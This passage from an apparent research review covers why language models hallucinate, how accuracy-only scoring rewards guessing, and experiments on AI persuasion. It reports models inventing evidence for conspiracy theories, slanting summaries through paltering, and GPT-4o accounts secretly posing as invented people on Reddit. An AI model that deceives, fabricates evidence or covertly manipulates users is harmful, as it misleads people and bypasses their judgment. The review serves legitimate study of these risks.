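where V is the number of true statements, E is the number of false ones, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model's probabilities are. The first stage of training tends to keep δ small.

If someone never appears in the training text, for example, the model can do no better than give each of the 365 possible birthdays the same probability, 1/365. One of those dates is true and 364 are false. The threshold in the proof is 1/E, or 1/364, so every date falls just below it and the model sorts them all as false. That is wrong for the true half of the test and right for the false half, so the sorting error is 50%. Here δ is zero, and the formula gives a writing error of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. This is as expected, since a random date is wrong 364 times out of 365.

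The same example explains the confident tone. The model's probabilities are perfectly calibrated, because each date gets a 1 in 365 chance and is right that often. But the reply states a single date without giving that probability. The model could write "I don't know", but at this stage it is trained to resemble its training text, and people who write about birthdays mostly state them. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, show that adding expressions of ignorance to the training text wouldn't remove most of the problem.

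They can also estimate how common such gaps are, using a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of the butterflies in a collector's net belong to species she has caught only once, then about a fifth of her next catches will probably be species new to her. Similarly, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after the first stage of training. The facts it saw once indicate how many it never saw, but they aren't necessarily the ones it gets wrong. Models rarely make mistakes about capital cities, which appear in the text repeatedly.

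Models also make errors for reasons other than missing facts. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" because models process text as tokens rather than individual letters. A newer model that spelled the word out before answering got it right. Invented references are harder to explain by rarity, since most publications are mentioned several times online. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

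The proof also assumes that the training text contains no falsehoods. Real text does contain them, so real error rates should be higher, but the theory explains little about popular myths. *Innovation* (2026) points out that in the earlier version by Kalai and Vempala, a "fact" is any statement that belongs to the source of the documents, whether or not it is true. Early models often repeated common misconceptions, and in 2021 researchers built a test called TruthfulQA to measure this. Later stages of training have reduced such errors.

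### Tests that reward guessing

Models still hallucinate after those later stages, which developers use partly to get rid of falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues blame the way testers score models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else. A guess with a 10% chance of being right is then worth 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" is worth zero, so models have the same incentive to guess as students who bluff in exams. Of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit.

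They propose taking points off for wrong answers and telling the model how many. Suppose testers want a model to answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. They give 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −3 for a wrong one. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, a guess scores *p* − 3(1 − *p*) on average, or 4*p* − 3. That is 0.6 points at 90%, zero at 75% and −0.6 at 60%. For any threshold *t*, the right penalty is *t*/(1 − *t*), which is 1 point for 50% and 9 points for 90%.

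Penalizing wrong answers can reverse a ranking. The assistant in the earlier example got 890 of 900 everyday questions right and 60 of 100 obscure ones. On accuracy alone, it scores 950 if it answers everything and 890 if it declines the obscure questions. With a 3-point penalty for each wrong answer, it scores 950 − 150 = 800 if it answers everything and 890 − 30 = 860 if it declines the obscure questions. But it can gain the extra 60 points only if it can tell which questions are obscure.

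Kalai and colleagues tried a simple way of doing that on four leading models from late 2025. They used SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, such as which years a named politician was vice president. In the double-checked version, the model answered each question twice, judged whether its answers agreed, and declined to answer if they didn't. The percentages of wrong answers and refusals below follow from their published scores with and without a 1-point penalty.

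| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right, double-checked | Wrong, double-checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 34% | 20% |

Double-checking removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers from three of the models and a third from Claude Opus 4.5. It also removed some of every model's correct answers, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would leave it out. In Kelly and colleagues' tests, asking GPT-6.2 Astra again rarely exposed a mistake. Double-checking probably works better here because a model with no information about a date tends to make up a different one each time.

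When Kalai and colleagues stated the scoring rule in the question, all four models declined more often as the penalty for a wrong answer rose, but not often enough. Without the double check, all four scored below zero when the penalty was 3 points, which is worse than if they had declined every question.

These results establish that accuracy scores reward guessing, but not that the scores are why developers produce models that guess. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI, which could train its own models to decline more often whatever the tests reward. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports significantly fewer hallucinations from GPT-5, at a time when most popular tests still gave no credit for "I don't know", so developers evidently have some room to reduce errors despite the incentive. Web search also reduces errors when it finds a page with the answer, but when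 it finds nothing, an accuracy score still rewards a guess.

### How sure assistants are, and how often they are wrong

An assistant that makes mistakes could still help Ana if its stated confidence matched how often it was right. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) compared stated confidence with accuracy for 11 models. Across six sets of questions, the models reported 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time.

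The nine-point gap depends a good deal on the choice of questions. The models were overconfident on hard logic problems and underconfident on easier science and reading questions, a pattern that psychologists have long found in people. With more easy questions, the models might have shown no overconfidence on average. In one of the six sets, the models judged ready-made answers, about half of them deliberately false, instead of answering questions themselves.

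Michael and colleagues asked models to guess the age at which a person of a given sex and minimum age would die, and to give the probability that the guess was within a certain number of years. Changing this margin varied the difficulty while keeping everything else the same. They took the true probabilities from US government life tables. The models' stated confidence rose as the margin widened, but not by enough. It was 34.2% for a margin of one year, when the true probability was 9.6%, and 80.5% for a margin of 20 years, when the true probability was 92.0%.

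Models that reason step by step before answering were much better at estimating their chance of being right on this task. Their confidence averaged 53.5% and their real chance of being right 54.2%, while the other models averaged 66.5% and 52.8%. The correlation between stated confidence and the real probability was 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the rest. These results suggest that something inside a model separates its good answers from its bad ones. All 11 models date from 2024 or 2025, so newer ones may do better.

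Training a model to be an assistant seems to damage its calibration. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six open models before and after this training on multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. Accuracy rose by 3.7 percentage points on average, but the typical gap between confidence and accuracy grew by 13.1 points. Formatting the questions as a chat added another 2.7 points. According to earlier research cited in the paper, one likely reason is that the programs that score answers during training favour confident ones, whether or not they are correct.

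Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own than when a user offers the same answer. The average difference was between 16 and 27 points, depending on how the researchers asked for the models' confidence. Ana could therefore try opening a new conversation, presenting the assistant's answer as her own and asking how likely it is to be right, instead of asking the assistant how sure it is. The study used small and medium-sized models, so it's unclear how well this works on the assistants most people use.

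No single error rate describes assistants in late 2026. Without double-checking, the four models in the table got between 28% and 47% of the SimpleQA questions wrong, but SimpleQA consists of questions that are hard for models, and all four models have successors. The error rate on everyday questions is probably much lower, because most of them concern facts that appear many times in the training text.

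## How assistants persuade

Error rates compare an assistant's answers with the facts. Researchers who study persuasion measure how far the answers move the people who read them.

### Persuading, informing and manipulating

*Persuasion* is changing what someone believes through communication, whether or not the new belief is true. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, uses the word more narrowly, to mean changing people's minds with reasons they can inspect and reject, and contrasts it with manipulation, which relies on deceiving them. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, prefer the broad sense, which includes both reasoned argument and manipulation but excludes coercion. The broad sense suits experiments better, because a system instructed to change someone's opinion may use good arguments and tricks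 in the same reply.

Informing someone means giving them good grounds for a true belief. This often persuades them too, but an assistant can also persuade without informing, as the one that said yes about nearly every herb could have done with Ana. Manipulation changes a belief by getting around the person's judgment, for instance with a lie or false urgency.

Some cases are hard to classify. Suppose Ana's town is voting on whether to close its centre to cars, and she asks an assistant what the closure would do. The company that runs the assistant supports the closure and has secretly told it to argue in favour. The assistant gives Ana ten facts, all true, relevant and favourable to the closure. She can inspect and reject each one, so by Simon's test this looks like persuasion. But she probably takes the list for a fair sample of the evidence and concludes that there is little to say on the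 other side. If the company had opposed the closure, the assistant might have found ten facts against it just as easily. The secrecy pushes this case towards manipulation. If the company had disclosed that the assistant was campaigning for the closure, Ana could have read the list as she would read a leaflet from one side.

### Measuring a change of mind

In a typical experiment, people rate their agreement with a statement, such as "the town centre should be closed to cars", from 0 to 100. They then talk to an assistant instructed to argue for the statement, and rate their agreement again. A control group, chosen at random, has a conversation about something unrelated or no conversation at all. Suppose both groups start at an average of 40, and the group that talked to the assistant ends at 52 and the control group at 42. The effect is the difference between the final averages, 10 points.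 Without the control group, researchers would attribute the whole 12-point rise to the assistant, though 2 points of it would have happened anyway.

A 10-point effect is the average change in people's ratings, not the share of people who switched sides. Everyone might have moved 10 points, or a fifth of them might have moved 50 while the rest stayed put. The average also doesn't show whether people moved towards the truth, and most of these experiments concern policies on which there is no agreed right answer. Researchers usually take the second rating within minutes of the conversation, so they need a separate follow-up to find out whether the change lasts.

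### What makes an assistant more persuasive

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments of this kind. Many of the researchers worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of AI. Between December 2024 and May 2025, they had British adults discuss politics with 19 models instructed to persuade them. The three experiments had 42,357 different participants, or 76,977 counting those who took part more than once each time. The conversations covered 707 political positions, balanced between left and right, and lasted nine minutes on average.

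The researchers varied one factor at a time to see what increased the effect. For comparison, they estimated the effect of a leading model of the time at about 10 points.

| What the researchers changed | Extra effect, in points |
|---|---|
| Conversation with GPT-4o instead of a 200-word message from it | 2.9 |
| Conversation with GPT-4.5 instead of a 200-word message from it | 3.6 |
| Ten times as much computing power in the first stage of training | 1.6 |
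| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.5 |
| Choosing the most persuasive of several drafts (open models) | 2.3 |
| Choosing the most persuasive of several drafts (companies' own models) | 0.6 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Tailoring the argument to the person | 0.4 |

The written messages moved people by 6 to 7 points, so conversation was about 50% more persuasive. Smaller American studies had found a smaller difference. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) reported in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* that neither interactive nor tailored messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

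Model size affected persuasiveness less than one might expect. The August 2024 and March 2025 versions of GPT-4o were probably about the same size and differed only in what OpenAI did after the first stage of training. The difference in their persuasiveness was larger than the 3.2-point gain that Hackenburg and colleagues would predict from a hundred times as much computing power. OpenAI presumably wasn't trying to make the newer version better at political argument, so a developer can change how persuasive its assistant is without meaning to.

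The researchers also trained models specifically to persuade. They used 56,283 earlier conversations to train a second program to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn, the assistant wrote at least twelve drafts, and the person saw the one with the highest predicted effect. This made a small open model, which anyone can download and modify, at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Training models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations had no significant effect.

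Tailoring did little to increase persuasion, despite years of worry about political messages aimed at individual voters. In some versions the model had the person's age, gender, education, party and explanation of their view, but no method of tailoring added more than a point.

The researchers also compared eight sets of instructions. Telling the models to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.3 points, and telling them to provide facts and evidence moved people by 10.6. Appealing to the person's moral values did worse than simply telling them to be persuasive, as did deep canvassing, a technique from doorstep campaigning in which the persuader first draws out the other person's views and listens. These techniques may work better for people than for the models in the experiment, because someone may not care whether a machine has listened.

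A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

### More claims, and more false ones

After the factual instruction succeeded, Hackenburg and colleagues measured *information density*, the number of checkable factual claims an assistant makes in a conversation. They used GPT-4o to extract 466,769 such claims from about 91,000 conversations. Assistants were more persuasive under instructions that produced more claims, by about 0.3 points for each extra claim. With the factual instruction, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. Information density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all conditions, and for 75% among the companies' own models.

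This evidence is limited because the researchers randomly assigned instructions, not numbers of claims, and an instruction to use evidence may also change the length and tone of a reply. The correlation across instructions, 0.77, is also imprecise, with a plausible range from 0.09 to 0.99. A later experiment, described below, was a stronger test because it limited how much an assistant could write.

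An assistant that makes 25 claims in a nine-minute conversation makes about one every 20 seconds. This leaves people little time to weigh any of them, so those who change their minds may not have done so by weighing the facts.

Some of the claims were false. A model with web search rated each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100, and in a sample its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.84). Overall, 81% of claims scored above 50, which the researchers counted as accurate. The share was lower when the most persuasive models followed the factual instruction, which was the most persuasive one. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share was 62% with that instruction and 78% with the others. For GPT-4.5, it was 56% compared with 70% in one experiment, and 72% compared with 82% in another.

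The number of claims also rose, so the effect on a reader is larger than the drop in accuracy alone would cause. A conversation with 25 claims, 62% of them accurate, contains nine or ten inaccurate ones, while one with 10 claims, 78% accurate, contains about two. The first conversation also contains about twice as many accurate claims, so the reader learns more truths and more falsehoods, usually without being able to tell them apart.

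Other ways of raising persuasiveness also lowered accuracy. Choosing the most persuasive draft lowered the accuracy of the open models by 2.2 percentage points, and claims from the newer GPT-4o were 12.5 points less accurate than those from the older one. For the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, the researchers estimated an effect of 15.9 points, or 26.1 among people who had started out opposed. These conversations averaged 22.5 claims, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate, across all conversations.

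The falsehoods don't seem to make models more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one large open model to make things up, it made slightly more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. The inaccuracy is more likely a by-product of making many claims. A model that has to keep producing claims probably uses well-known facts first and then moves on to obscure ones. Kalai and colleagues showed that models have less information about obscure facts and tend to guess. If so, the trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy isn't inevitable, because a model that could look up each claim would have less need to guess. Training by imitation already raised accuracy by 4.9 percentage points with no loss of persuasiveness.

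### Assistants against champion debaters

A person can't type 25 facts in a few minutes, so assistants might have an advantage over even very skilled persuaders. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, using 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 participants. The models, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, were instructed to provide information. Nobody told the participants whether their partner was a human or an AI.

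The human persuaders ranged from ordinary online workers to champion debaters. All 56 debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policies for debate, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

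| Human persuaders | Effect of the humans, in points | Lead of the AI models, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters' coaching consisted of two four-hour sessions with the AI that had beaten them. They could see how far each of their own conversations had shifted the other person's view, and what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards they made about 50% more claims, but their one-point improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. The most persuasive individual human had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, four points below the AI average. Among people who began by opposing a position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with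 24% to 34% after talking to humans, depending on the group.

The researchers then limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed. It normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. Under these limits, the AI made about 12 claims per conversation instead of 37, and it was no longer more persuasive than the coached debaters. People also rated its arguments as weaker and said they had learned less. These ratings fell almost twice as far as their ratings of how well the AI understood them.

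This is better evidence for information density than the earlier correlation, because the researchers changed the AI's output directly. Across 13 human and AI conditions, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasiveness. But a partner who writes less and more slowly also gives people more time to think of objections, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of the number of claims from the effect of pace. People were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

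People usually know when they are using an AI assistant, and that may make them easier to persuade. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but some people believed they were talking to a person and others to an AI. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many people turned out to think of an AI's position as fixed, so they saw little point in arguing with it.

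In their last experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether people would act on what they heard. Claude Opus 4.6 competed with 18 canvassers from the same firm to raise money for Save the Children, a charity for which the firm had collected more than £800,000. After the conversation, each person could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised an extra 6.6 pence per person and the AI an extra 21.3 pence. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, objects that decisions about fractions of a pound may be a poor guide to donations outside the lab. The money was real, but people had only just received it and could lose at most £1.

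Most of these effects faded. In a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect on political attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the charity conversations, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

### Voters in three countries

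Assistants can shift voters' support for candidates, although people may hold firmer views about candidates than about policies. Hause Lin and colleagues tested assistants on voters before national elections and published the results in *Nature* in December 2025. According to AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026), more than 2,300 Americans took part two months before the 2024 presidential election. An assistant arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. The 3.9-point shift was about four times the effect of television-style advertisements tested in earlier elections. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, the shift was about 10 points. The American effects were probably smaller because nearly everyone had already heard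 a lot about both candidates.

The assistants relied mostly on politeness and evidence, and they became less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from using facts. Nature Asia's summary of the study quotes a commentary pointing out that the assistants spread inaccuracies unevenly, even when explicitly told to be truthful.

The researchers assigned each assistant a side, so an assistant's support for Harris was no evidence about Harris. Individual facts in the conversation could still be good evidence, but a voter who shifted her view because the overall case seemed strong was responding partly to the researchers' choice of side.

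### Why campaigns haven't shown the same effects

In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) looked for signs that AI was winning votes for campaigns in the American midterm elections of November 2026 and found none. Such signs would be expected if an assistant can move opinions by 10 points in 10 minutes. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans accounted for about 90% of the spending, yet they lost, and polls had underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races. Tadepalli adds that foreign influence operations using ChatGPT have gained little attention. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) finds that AI can increase the quantity and quality of such operations, but that their effect on public opinion remains uncertain.

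The election result is weak evidence either way. The experiments found their largest effects in conversations, and advertisements aren't conversations. An election also gives a single result with many causes. If AI had won the Republicans an extra half a percent of the vote, a four-point polling error in the other direction would have hidden it. Successful covert campaigns may also go undiscovered.

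Tadepalli's more telling figure comes from a campaign in which a chatbot texted voters and only 1.7% replied. If everyone who replied had moved 10 points, the average shift among all the voters contacted would have been 0.17 points. Simon likewise argues that persuading people is easier than getting their attention. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that, once a campaign has paid to reach people, AI costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods. That saving is useful but much smaller than the fall in the cost of writing the messages.

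AI has persuaded people outside the laboratory when they were paying attention. Linch describes an experiment in which researchers in Zurich secretly ran GPT-4o accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The accounts changed more minds than about 98% of the forum's human users. They also posed as invented people, including a rape victim and a trauma counsellor, which was manipulation even in Simon's narrow sense.

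The most direct comparison of persuasion in surveys and in daily life comes from *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026). The researchers built an assistant and recruited 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, the researchers secretly instructed one group's assistant to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Eight weeks later, the group's opinions had moved by 0.05 points on a five-point scale, or 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary). Another group used an unmodified assistant and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income during the final survey. Their opinions moved by 0.49 points, or 0.36 standard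 deviations. In a yes-or-no vote, the open conversation would have shifted 21% of votes, while the secret campaign would have shifted about 1%, too few to distinguish from none.

Tadepalli suggests that people who volunteer for experiments may hold their views only weakly. Weak views could inflate every result in this field, but they can't explain the tenfold gap Velez and colleagues found, because they assigned people to the groups at random from one pool. Lack of opportunity explains more of the gap. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the app, 40% of the people the secret campaign targeted never had a conversation that mentioned basic income.

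Lack of opportunity explains only part of the gap. If the campaign affected only the 60% who had such a conversation, its effect on them would have been about 0.057 standard deviations, still only a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. These people typically had just a few such conversations, and the assistant mentioned basic income only in passing, so they met far fewer claims than people whose whole conversation was about it. Timing also exaggerates the gap, because the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, whereas some of the campaign's remarks were weeks old by the final survey.

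Competing messages probably reduce the effects further. In all these experiments only one side had an assistant arguing for it, whereas in an election voters also hear from the other side, friends and newspapers, and see events for themselves. If both parties used equally good assistants, each might persuade many people and the result might hardly change. None of these experiments tested competing messages, but they would help explain why so little of the AI's effect was left after several months.

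An assistant doesn't have to compete for attention when the user raises the subject herself. Earlier in their study, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with the assistant. They secretly instructed it to present social media favourably to some participants, chosen at random, and it gave the rest a balanced account. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times as much as the secret campaign on basic income, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. Unlike these paid participants, Ana would ask about the town centre because she wanted to know how to vote.

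## Whether true claims persuade better than false ones

Most of the political questions in these experiments have no agreed right answer, so the results can't show whether an assistant is more persuasive when it is right. If it is, making skilful arguments easy to produce should leave people better informed overall, even if some people use assistants to mislead. Otherwise, people's beliefs depend a good deal on who instructs the assistant.

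### The hopeful argument

True claims usually have more and better evidence behind them than false ones. For example, anyone who argues that NASA faked the Moon landings has to explain away the rocks that astronauts brought back. Strong arguments also persuade people more than weak ones do. When making a good case took days of skilled work, a liar who could pay for that work could outdo an expert who couldn't. Assistants now make arguments very easy to produce. Once everyone can have as many well-written arguments as they like, the quality of the evidence should decide who wins, which should favour the truth.

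*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) gives a version of this argument and a reason to doubt it. An assistant that makes up facts isn't limited to real evidence, and people respond to how strong an argument looks. Ana can't tell a real fact about liver enzymes from an invented one, so the true side's better evidence helps persuade her only if it also looks better.

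### Talking believers out of conspiracy theories

The most encouraging early evidence came from people who seemed unlikely to respond to evidence. For *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) recruited Americans who believed a conspiracy theory, meaning a claim that powerful people had secretly plotted to cause something. Each person described the theory and the evidence for it in their own words. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence for three rounds, which took about eight minutes. A control group talked to it about a neutral topic, such as whether dogs are better than cats.

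On a scale from 0 to 100, belief fell 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first experiment and 12.3 points more in the second, a drop of about a fifth from where people had started. In the first experiment, 27% of those who discussed their theory ended up below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group. The effect was just as large two months later, whereas most of the effects on political attitudes described earlier had faded by follow-up. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the assistant's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading.

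*Science*, which published the study, later issued an expression of concern about it. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the paper and its analysis code had applied the screening rules differently, and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. In September 2026 Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data, with 2,044 people in the main analyses instead of 2,190, and the drop was still about 20%. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the result in two experiments of their own (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*).

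Later experiments suggest that facts account for most of the persuasion. In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) had an AI talk to Republicans who believed that fraud had affected the 2020 election. Arguments tailored to people's values worked no better than arguments tailored to their information. In ADL's *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, a debunking conversation lowered belief more than a statement that the theory was a dangerous conspiracy.

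These results support the idea that good arguments persuade people, even those with firm views. But the assistant nearly always argued for the truth, so the results can't show that false arguments would have been less persuasive. The 2024 study contains only a hint that they would have been. About two dozen participants named a conspiracy that really happened, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's secret mind-control experiments, and the assistant didn't lower their belief on average. With so few people, the true effect could have been a large increase or decrease in belief.

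### Arguing both sides

Costello and colleagues' 2026 experiments fairly compared how well an AI assistant persuades people when it argues for a conspiracy theory and when it argues against one. The results cover 3,996 American adults across four experiments. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rated its truth between 25 and 75 out of 100, and was randomly assigned an assistant that argued for or against it. An AI model with web search rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true, so an assistant that argued for one was nearly always promoting a falsehood. In three of the four experiments, the instructions allowed the assistant to invent evidence on either side.

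Because participants started out undecided, both sides had about the same room to move them. For the same reason, the results may not carry over to committed believers or to people who had never taken the theory seriously.

The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o with almost all its safeguards removed. The model raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for a theory and lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against one, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The second experiment used the standard GPT-4o, which followed the instruction to promote conspiracies just as readily, raising belief by 11.9 points and lowering it by 12.9. One participant began 49% confident that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour, and was 99% confident after a conversation in which GPT-4o invented evidence for the theory.

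Arguing for the truth more often produced large changes in belief, an advantage the averages don't show. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the assistant argued against their theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. Promotion tended to persuade many people that the theory might have some truth to it, while debunking led a smaller number to abandon it almost completely. The same pattern appeared in the fourth experiment, which used newer models.

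People rated the assistant more highly when it promoted a conspiracy theory than when it debunked one. In the first experiment, they rated the strength of its arguments at 4.11 out of 5 when it was promoting and 3.84 when it was debunking, and said the promoting assistant gave them more new information. The second experiment found similar differences. This is probably because everyone had picked a theory they found partly believable, so the assistant agreed with them when it promoted the theory and challenged them when it debunked it. Trust in AI also rose slightly more after promotion than after debunking.

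So people may well respond to strong arguments, as the hopeful argument assumes, but the arguments they found strong were often false. This fits Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that people barely notice when a conversation contains more falsehoods. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found that true answers had an advantage only among people who were already very confident, and had none when the advice was a static hint.

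### When the assistant may use only accurate claims

In the third experiment, the standard GPT-4o did the same task but had to use accurate and truthful arguments. As in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, an AI model with web search rated the claims, and the researchers counted those scoring below 40 out of 100 as false.

| Version of GPT-4o | Change when promoting, in points | Change when debunking, in points | False claims when promoting | False claims when debunking |
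|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| Standard, accurate claims only | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% | 4.0% |

The instruction to use only real evidence cut the effect of promoting falsehoods by about two-thirds and made no clear difference to the effect of debunking them. This supports the first step of the hopeful argument, because it was harder to argue for a falsehood than for the truth using only real evidence.

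But weaker evidence explains only part of the fall. In 15% of the conversations, the assistant was told to promote the theory but didn't. It often listed accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief fell by 14.4 points in these conversations. For the average across all conversations to be +4.6, the assistant must have raised belief by about 8 points in the others. So a little over half of the drop from 11.9 to 4.6 points came from less persuasive promotion, and the rest came from conversations in which the assistant didn't promote the theory. This split is rough, since the assistant may have followed the instruction mostly for theories that had some real evidence in their favour.

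The table also shows that when the version without safeguards argued against conspiracies, more than a tenth of its claims were false. Some people will have moved towards the truth because of a false claim, which makes their belief more accurate without giving them good grounds for it.

All these percentages depend on an AI model's ratings of which claims are false, but errors in individual ratings are unlikely to explain a fall from 22.8% to 5.9%.

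### Misleading people with true statements

An assistant that used mostly accurate claims still raised belief in theories that were mostly false. In the quarter of conversations with the highest average accuracy, among those where the assistant promoted a theory, belief rose by 10.7 points in the first experiment, 11.5 in the second and 5.1 in the third. Costello and colleagues call this *paltering*, which means misleading someone with true statements, either by leaving out context or by placing facts side by side so that they suggest something false.

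Suppose a town's reservoir runs low, and an assistant argues that the water company drained it to push up prices. The assistant cites three true facts: the company opened the reservoir's gates in March, it applied to raise its prices in April, and one of its directors sold her lakeside house in May. But the company opens the gates every March to make room for the spring rain, it reviews its prices every April, and the director had taken a job abroad.

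A reader who doesn't know the background might think each of the three facts is three times as likely with a plot as without one. If she started out 10% confident in the plot, her odds were 1 to 9. Multiplying by 3 for each fact brings them to 27 to 9, or 75%. A reader who knows the background would see that each fact was about equally likely either way, so she should stay at about 10%.

Costello and colleagues call the truth of the separate claims *local* and the truth of the conclusion *global*. Here every separate claim is true, but the conclusion is false.

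Assistants can do something similar without an instruction to mislead. *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) gave 12 models three facts for a decision and three against it. The count treats versions with and without step-by-step reasoning as separate models. Each model wrote one neutral summary and one for an organisation with a goal, such as a bank that wanted people to take up an investment. The instructions didn't say how to pursue the goal.

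Even when they had a goal, the models included 98.5% of the inconvenient facts, but they changed the order and the wording. In pairs of favourable and unfavourable facts, the share with the favourable fact first rose by about 11 percentage points on average. All 12 models also worded the facts in ways that suited the organisation better, much as "just $8,900" makes a cost sound small. Most models showed almost no distortion in legal scenarios, so it is avoidable. Giannouris and colleagues' scores measure the summaries, not their effect on readers, who may have come away with much the same impression from both versions.

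### Checking claims one by one

A common way to check a long answer is to split it into separate claims, look each one up and report the share that are true. This would have caught many of the false claims GPT-4o made up in the first two experiments, but it would rate every claim in the reservoir argument as true.

*Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (2025) tests such checkers on misleading texts built entirely from true statements, reordered to suggest a false story. On a measure where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect, existing checkers scored below 65%. Language models that read the whole text at once did no better, so the problem isn't only that checkers split the text into separate claims.

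Readers infer things that a text never states. *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (2026) gives the example of a sentence suggesting that John broke up with Marilyn because of a fight. If he had already decided to leave her, the sentence is misleading even though it fits the facts. *SoK* (2026), a survey of fact-checking by formal logic, acknowledges that this limits such methods and adds that splitting a text into claims can keep each claim true but lose what the claims imply together. The limit matters less for arithmetic. One system in the survey checked financial claims against companies' official filings and accepted none of 600 incorrect ones.

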